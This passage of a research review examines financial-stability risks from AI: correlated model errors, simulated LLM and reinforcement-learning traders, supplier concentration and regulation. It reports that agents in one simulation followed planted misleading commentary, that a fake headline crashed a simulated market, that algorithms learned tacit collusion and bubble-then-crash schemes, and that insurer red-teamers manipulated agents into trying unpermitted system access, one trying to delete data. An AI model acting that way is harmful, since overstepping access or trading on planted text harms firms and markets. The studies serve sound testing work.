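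This is weak evidence for a general law. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and ordinary significance tests overstate the result's significance. The result on providers is weaker still, because the paper lists eight models across its experiments, two from each of four developers, and any seven of them include only three same-developer pairs. Most of the models were small or already old, and the strongest was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

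The residuals also include more than errors. Ross and colleagues removed only the response to the price gap, so two models that both take sensible account of analysts' views will have similar residuals. Weaker models' residuals may match less closely because their answers are more erratic.

Other measurements also show substantial similarity between models. Ross and colleagues cite Kim's comparison of more than 350 LLMs, which found that when two models both answered incorrectly, they gave the same answer roughly 60% of the time. Random errors would match only a third of the time on a question with three wrong options. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a prediction-market study in which ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a correlation of 0.78 between two leading models' measures of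 sentiment, but that figure is harder to interpret because two models that read the news correctly ought to agree.

### A simulated market with misleading commentary

Ross and colleagues then put LLM traders into a simulated market for one asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and dropped to 90 after another third. The LLMs traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random, and the price moved with the balance of orders. Each run used a single LLM, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Gemini model.

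As LLMs replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. This is unsurprising, since the LLMs received an estimate of fair value and the noise traders traded at random. When all the traders were LLMs, the average gap between the price and the true value was about 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders when it saw a mispricing, although it was the least capable of the three on general tests.

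In a further test, every agent read eight comments each round, all claiming that this estimate was 25–30% too high and that traders should use a lower one. When the true value was 120 and the price 100, an agent that accepted the comments would put the value at about 92 to 96 and sell. With LLMs alone in the market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with noise traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. With neutral comments, the figure was 100% for all three.

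The commentary told the agents what to conclude, so the test partly measures how readily they follow instructions in what they read. Real news is seldom unanimous, and some traders would have private reasons to disagree. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times and did not show the same comments to people, who might also have been misled. Their result shows that a shared false belief can turn a stabilising group of AI traders into a destabilising one, but not how often this would happen.

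### Shared mistakes without herding

Hansen and Lee's agents hardly ever followed other traders, while those of Ross and colleagues made the same mistake as one another. The results are compatible because the two experiments gave agents different kinds of information. Hansen and Lee's computer drew a separate signal for each trader it picked, so the signals' errors were independent, and many of them cancel out if every agent trades on its own signal. Ross and colleagues gave all their agents the same commentary, so agents that ignored other traders and relied on their own reading still relied on the same false claim.

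An aversion to herding therefore protects a market only if traders have different information or interpret it differently. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI's reliance on private information might make reactions to news more varied. But if firms bought the same data feed and ran it through similar models, their "private" signals would be nearly identical. Ignoring other traders' trades could even make matters worse, because an agent that does so cannot learn from them that its own signal is wrong.

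### AI advisers that sell together

In a simulation published in October 2026, the independent researcher Kohli found that correlated opinions need not cause a market-wide sell-off. Kohli modelled AI advisers that manage portfolios for large numbers of clients. The program uses no LLM and generates the advisers' opinions at random, with correlations based on measurements of real models. It combines the price effects of their trades with real daily returns on 20 large US shares from 1990 to 2022. Some advisers automatically sell when volatility rises, and some halve a client's shareholdings after the portfolio falls more than 15% from its peak.

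One provider accounts for about 80% of consumer chatbot use, and at that concentration the advisers' opinions were equivalent to about two independent ones. Spreading clients across a very large number of providers would raise that number only to 3.5. Yet greater concentration did not deepen falls in the whole market, because differences of opinion mostly moved money from one share to another. Automatic selling rules did deepen them, because they reacted to the same price falls at the same time. The AI advisers contributed 1.47 to 1.90 times as much to the worst five-day falls as traditional robo-advisers, which held identical opinions but reviewed each client only every 21 trading days, on staggered dates.

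Kohli tested several remedies on identical simulated histories. The most effective combination varied the advisers' risk thresholds, spread their sales over several days and added a circuit breaker tied to their share of trading. These measures reduced the advisers' contribution to the worst falls by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Diversifying providers changed that contribution by only 0.2%, and adding random noise to the advisers' opinions increased it.

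These results depend on how much influence the simulation gives the AI's views. Each client has a fixed target for the share of wealth held in equities, and the AI's views shift the portfolio only modestly around it. A shared model that urged everyone to leave the stock market would be more dangerous. A single compromised provider had about 5.7 times as much reach in a concentrated market as in a diversified one. Kohli estimates that AI advisers holding 10% of the market would have deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, but this figure depends on how much their trades are assumed to move prices.

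Wang and Saxena reached a similar conclusion about automatic limits. They recorded how three real LLMs traded a position, then filled a simulated market with agents that behaved the same way. When 400 agents sold as prices fell, a crash the size of the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. Hard loss limits outside the LLM removed the effect, as did a mechanism that froze orders without waiting for the model to respond. A single fake headline could also crash this market, and the trading pause that US exchanges apply to individual shares never started in the 300 runs.

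### Algorithms that learn to collude

The agents described so far gain nothing from acting together, but other trading algorithms can. Many of these use reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earn a reward, and they can behave very differently from LLMs. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) compared the two in a simulated mutual fund whose investors must decide whether to withdraw their money. Investors using Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. LLM investors understood the logic of the situation but held differing beliefs, which made them harder to predict.

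Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied reinforcement-learning traders with private information about an asset. A large order earns such a trader more immediately, but it moves the price and reveals the trader's information. If all the informed traders hold back, they can profit for longer, but each is tempted to trade more than the others. Dou and colleagues report that, in simulations, the algorithms learned to hold back together and earned more than they would have by competing, "without agreement, communication, or intent."

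This happened in two ways, which Goldstein (2026) labelled "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity" in a presentation at a European Central Bank forum. In the first, the algorithms treat an unusual price move as a sign that a rival has traded too aggressively, and respond by trading aggressively themselves. The threat of lower profits keeps all of them cautious. The second arises in noisy markets, where an aggressive trade can lose money through bad luck, so an algorithm may drop aggressive trading too early and never learn that it would have been profitable. If several algorithms share this bias, they all trade cautiously without any such threat. Either way, the market becomes less liquid and prices carry less information. Competition authorities usually look for an agreement between firms, but neither mechanism involves one.

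Collusion of this kind makes markets work less well but does not by itself cause a crash. A follow-up study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes how it could lead to one. The study considers algorithms that plan ahead by considering how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. They trade alongside "positive-feedback" investors, who buy because prices have risen, and arbitrageurs, who would normally correct mispricing but have limited means. A few informed AI speculators can buy aggressively at the same time, wait for the positive-feedback investors to push the price higher, and then sell together. Goldstein's slides describe the result as a bubble followed by a crash-like reversal, with higher volatility and greater fragility. Knowledge at Wharton covered the study in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026).

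The scheme resembles the one used by Hall's imagined agent Flo. It needs only a few large speculators, enough trend-followers to exploit and arbitrageurs too constrained to stop it. The speculators need not use similar models, because a shared opportunity for profit coordinates them. The studies show that simulated algorithms can learn such behaviour, but not whether any firm's trading system has done so in a real market.

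### Project Logos

In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) simulate markets in which LLM-based agents act as portfolio managers.

The project will compare LLM-based managers with managers that follow fixed rules, under the same conditions. This should help to separate the effects of using an LLM from those of automation in general, which matters given Kohli's results. The researchers plan to observe how the LLM agents interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints over time, and which conditions strengthen or weaken correlated decisions. Because the project concerns portfolio allocation, it is better suited to studying crowded holdings like those of August 2007 than the split-second trading of a flash crash. The work was still under way when the BIS last updated its project page, on 4 June 2026, and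 the page gave no results.

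## Dependence on a few AI providers: surveys, outages and rules

Firms' reliance on outside suppliers is easier to measure than the similarity of their trades, because a firm usually knows who its suppliers are. Some of the best public figures come from the UK, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, survey the industry about AI every two years or so. The Bank of England published the latest results on 26 October in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

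### Who supplies the AI

Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, meaning those with the greatest effect on the firm's finances, customers or decisions. These figures come from DIGIT and from Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. The table compares them with those in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

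| UK survey | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Highly material systems from third parties | 35% | 53% |
| Highly material systems as a share of all AI systems | 16% | 7% |
| Share of the three largest cloud suppliers | 73% of named providers | 79% of cloud and computing relationships |

The first four rows measure roughly the same things in both years, but the regulators warned that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit direct comparison. The third-party share of highly material systems rose from 35% to 53%, but highly material third-party systems fell as a share of all AI systems, from about 5.6% in 2024 (35% of 16%) to 3.7% in 2026 (53% of 7%). Their number still rose by at least half, since firms reported more highly material systems than before, but the number of respondents rose by two-thirds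 from 118 in 2024. The percentages also depend heavily on large firms. The ten firms with the most AI systems reported 43% of the total, while almost half of firms reported ten or fewer.

The rise in the cloud figure from 73% in 2024 to 79% in 2026 is not evidence of growing concentration, because the two figures measure different things. In the 2024 survey, each firm listed its top three suppliers of cloud services, models and data, and the figure reflects how often firms named each supplier. The 2026 figure is based on the number of relationships and includes other computing services.

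The top three model suppliers' share of the names firms listed rose from 18% in 2022 to 44% in 2024, and the top three data suppliers' share rose from 25% to 33%. These lower shares can hide dependence on a single supplier. If every firm bought data from the same company and also listed two small suppliers that no other firm used, the top three would account for only about a third of the names, but that company's failure would affect every firm.

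The 39% figure probably understates dependence too. Generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems in 2026, so at least 17% of all systems were generative but did not count as third-party. Firms presumably built many of these themselves using an outside foundation model. Few firms could train such a model, and the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) notes that firms must often use an outside model or go without generative AI.

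Firms know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight reports that only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for their own, and that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. More than half said they struggled to apply their usual model checks to vendors' models. This lack of knowledge matters most when the purchased system measures risk. In 2024, third parties supplied 64% of AI applications in risk and compliance, one of the highest shares of any business area. The funds that lost money together in August 2007 had also used standard risk models from a few vendors.

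Surveys in other countries have found similar results. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) cites a 2024 Swiss survey in which over 90% of the institutions using AI used chatbots from AI companies. Many smaller Swiss institutions relied on outside suppliers for all their AI.

All these figures are self-reported, and most such surveys are voluntary. Firms judge for themselves which systems are critical, and surveys generally leave out the suppliers, who know more about what their products depend on. The published UK results are anonymous and aggregated, so they do not show whether two firms use the same version of a model for the same task, how long either could manage without it, or whether it makes their trades more alike. The FSB's survey of its members in early 2025 received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Few respondents collected any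 data on AI-related market correlations, and there was little evidence that they were examining in depth how easily firms could replace an AI supplier.

### How much firms let AI decide

Among the firms that completed the full UK survey, 80% used AI agents to support human decisions. Some 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy to start and carry out actions with little human involvement. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% expected to use agents within the next year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments.

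Two percent of the 105 respondents is about two firms. The 2% figure for full autonomy in the 2024 survey was a share of AI applications, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Even a small share of firms could matter a great deal if it included a major dealer or payment company.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. A firm with this policy can still feed AI forecasts into the conventional algorithms that place its orders. Human approval also does not make trades independent if many fund managers usually take the same model's advice. Limits on autonomy are more useful for slowing a sell-off and giving someone a chance to notice an obvious mistake than for keeping trades independent.

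The Bank of England has come to see the danger as more pressing over the year. In April, Breeden (2026) told Parliament's Treasury Committee, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms planned to use more of it. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

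In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) put more weight on cyber attacks and operational failures than on trading. The FPC wrote that agents and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had become more sophisticated, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, singly or in groups. It thought these developments were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability and linking firms more closely through "common technologies and providers". Firms in the UK survey had similar worries. Dependence on critical third parties was rated a high or severe concern by 40%, and 63% expected it to be one within one to three years. For AI-related cyber threats the figures were 57% and 80%.

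### Why two suppliers may be one

A bank that buys AI from two vendors may still depend on a single company further down the supply chain. The FSB divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers, and a failure would have different effects in each.

| Layer | Concentration, according to the FSB | Likely effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The most concentrated layer | Higher costs and slower expansion, while installed chips keep working |
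| Cloud computing | A few global companies | An immediate outage for the services that run there |
| Training data | Favours companies that already hold a lot of data | Shared errors in models, without an outage |
| Foundation models | Tends towards concentration because of high development costs | An outage, or different answers after an update |
| Applications | Varies by use | Many firms lose the same tool |

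Suppose one bank buys a fraud detector and another buys a document checker from a different vendor. Both vendors send their customers' text to the same foundation model, which runs on one company's cloud. The banks' records list different suppliers, but an outage of the model or the cloud would stop both tools. The Financial Stability Board calls such indirect suppliers "nth parties" and considers them among the hardest dependencies to assess. Some have no contract with the firms that depend on them, so a bank that builds on a free software library or a downloaded model may have little recourse if that code or model has a serious bug.

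Companies that operate in several layers strengthen these links. The large cloud providers increasingly offer their own models, tune them for their own infrastructure and sell the two together. These bundles are fast and convenient, but the FSB warns that they can make it more expensive to switch providers and harder to use one company's model with another's cloud. It expects AI agents to increase this dependence as firms connect them to more business tools.

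To replace a model, a firm has to adapt its instructions and software, reconnect its data, and check that the new model performs acceptably on the tasks that matter. It can do some of this in advance by keeping a second model ready, but that costs money, and the FSB notes that using too many providers can make a firm's systems harder to manage.

Even good backup plans can fail when everyone uses them at once. Suppose three equally large providers each run at 80% of capacity, and one goes down. If its customers split evenly between the other two, each must handle its own 80% plus another 40%, or 120% of its capacity. A supervisor could find every firm's plan sound and still miss the shortage. Providers can give priority to essential services, but someone must decide beforehand which services those are.

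Open-weight models can partly reduce this dependence, because a firm can run a copy on its own computers and keep using it if the developer goes offline. The FSB counted six models with open-source licences among the top 25 in a public ranking in July 2025, but found that firms still used proprietary ones more widely. Local copies don't reduce monoculture, because banks that run the same model still share its mistakes.

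In a report that Wraight describes, the industry body techUK argued that UK financial firms need not own their technology, and that control and a choice of suppliers matter more. The FSB acknowledges that outside suppliers can be more secure and reliable than a firm's own systems. But a choice of suppliers protects the financial system as a whole only if the alternatives have the capacity to take on new customers and do not share the same underlying infrastructure.

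### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The best-known recent failure of a shared supplier involved security software, not AI. Early on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. According to the company's analysis, the update used 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, and it crashed when it tried to read the missing one. Because Falcon ran in the core of the operating system, the fault crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again whenever they restarted.

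CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians still had to fix many of the crashed machines one at a time. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was large because many of the affected machines belonged to organisations that ran essential services. Capitec, a large South African bank, reported interruptions across the country. The London Stock Exchange's news service could not publish company announcements for a time, although trading continued.

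These organisations' computers failed together because they ran the same software, whatever each firm owned or owed. None of the organisations had made a similar decision about a share or a loan. In correlated trading, by contrast, the systems work as designed and the damage comes through prices. Circuit breakers can slow a cascade of sales, but they do not help when a bank's computers stop working.

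Sharing a supplier can make banks lose service at the same time, even if each bank's service is no less reliable. Suppose ten banks each use a tool that is unavailable 1% of the time. If each has its own supplier, and the suppliers fail independently, an average of 0.1 banks are without the tool at any moment, and all ten almost never lose it at once. If they share one supplier, the average is still 0.1, but all ten are without the tool for 1% of the year, or more than three and a half days. If the shared supplier's tool were unavailable only 0.2% of the time, a bank that considered only its own service would choose it over a separate supplier, but all ten banks would still lose the tool together for about 17.5 hours a year.

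Outages can also affect trading. If firms that usually stand ready to buy lose their systems, sellers elsewhere have fewer buyers. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper in which Cheng, Lin and Zhao found links between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variability of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors were using ChatGPT for its outages to affect the market.

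Such outages could also help researchers separate the effect of a shared model from that of shared news, because an outage removes the model at a known time without changing the news. Researchers would have to exclude outages caused by heavy trading.

### Rules for critical suppliers

Financial regulators have traditionally made each firm responsible for its own suppliers. The EU and the UK have now added direct oversight of suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The UK calls these suppliers critical third parties.

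In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, report major incidents, and plan how to leave suppliers that support important functions. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, and how easily they could replace it.

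The authorities published their first list of 19 companies on 18 November 2025. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as IBM, Oracle, SAP, Bloomberg and the data arm of the London Stock Exchange Group. No specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, was on it. One authority leads the oversight of each company and can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. If a company does not cooperate with its investigations, the authority can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The recommendations are not binding on the company, but as a last resort national supervisors can tell financial firms to suspend their use of its service.

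The UK started more slowly. Its rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply to a supplier only once the Treasury designates it, and by April 2026 it had designated none. The Treasury Committee criticised the delay, and its chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", Insurance Journal reported. The Treasury has since designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA began to oversee them on 13 July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* (2026), the regulators can set resilience standards, require the companies to test how they would cope with severe disruption, review their self-assessments and receive reports of serious incidents. Banks must still vet suppliers and prepare backups.

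The Treasury designated all four as cloud providers, though Google and Microsoft also sell AI models. The oversight covers only the resilience of the services the financial system depends on. Breeden wrote that the Treasury could also designate an AI supplier if the failure or disruption of its services would threaten financial stability.

That test concerns interruptions. A model that runs without a break but produces the same bad advice for every bank would pass the usual resilience tests. Requiring firms to spread their business among more suppliers might not help, because the experiment by Ross and colleagues found that sharing a provider made no significant difference to how closely models' errors matched.

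The FSB's guidance covers a wider range of risks but has no legal force. On 15 October 2026 the FSB published 12 sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI, which DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists. Four concern the whole organisation: strategy and oversight, clear accountability, AI risk management, and the ability to adapt as the technology changes. The other eight concern particular systems: risk assessment, choice of technology, data governance, explainability, performance monitoring, human oversight, cyber security and third-party risk. Under the practice on third-party risk, firms should consider concentration in the supply chain and how they would keep operating if they lost a supplier.

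In one of the FSB's case studies, testers at a large life insurer manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. An insurer's own testing can reveal such weaknesses, but the insurer cannot find out by itself how many of its competitors use the same model. Practices for individual firms are therefore not enough unless a supervisor combines what the firms report.

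### Financial harm in the EU's AI Code of Practice

The EU also has rules for the companies that develop foundation models. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in final form in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. The chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and deals with "systemic risk", which in the Act means large-scale harm.

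Developers that sign this chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The list does not include financial instability, although one of these risks could cause it, for instance if a model helped criminals attack a payment system. The Code does not require every signatory to assess whether its model might lead many traders to sell at once.

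Appendix 1.1 gives examples of other risks for signatories to consider where relevant, including risks to "economic security" and to critical sectors and infrastructure. The developer decides whether such a risk could be systemic for its model, considering features such as how fast the harm would spread and whether it could set off further harm. If so, the developer must give it the same kind of assessment as the four compulsory risks.

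A sell-off by trading agents that share a model could plausibly meet those criteria, since it would be fast and could cascade from one firm to another. But the developer would have trouble assessing this risk alone. It may know how its model responds to bad news, but not what its customers own, how much they have borrowed or whether they act on the model's answers. Financial supervisors can get much of that information from the firms, but they know far less about the model than the developer does.
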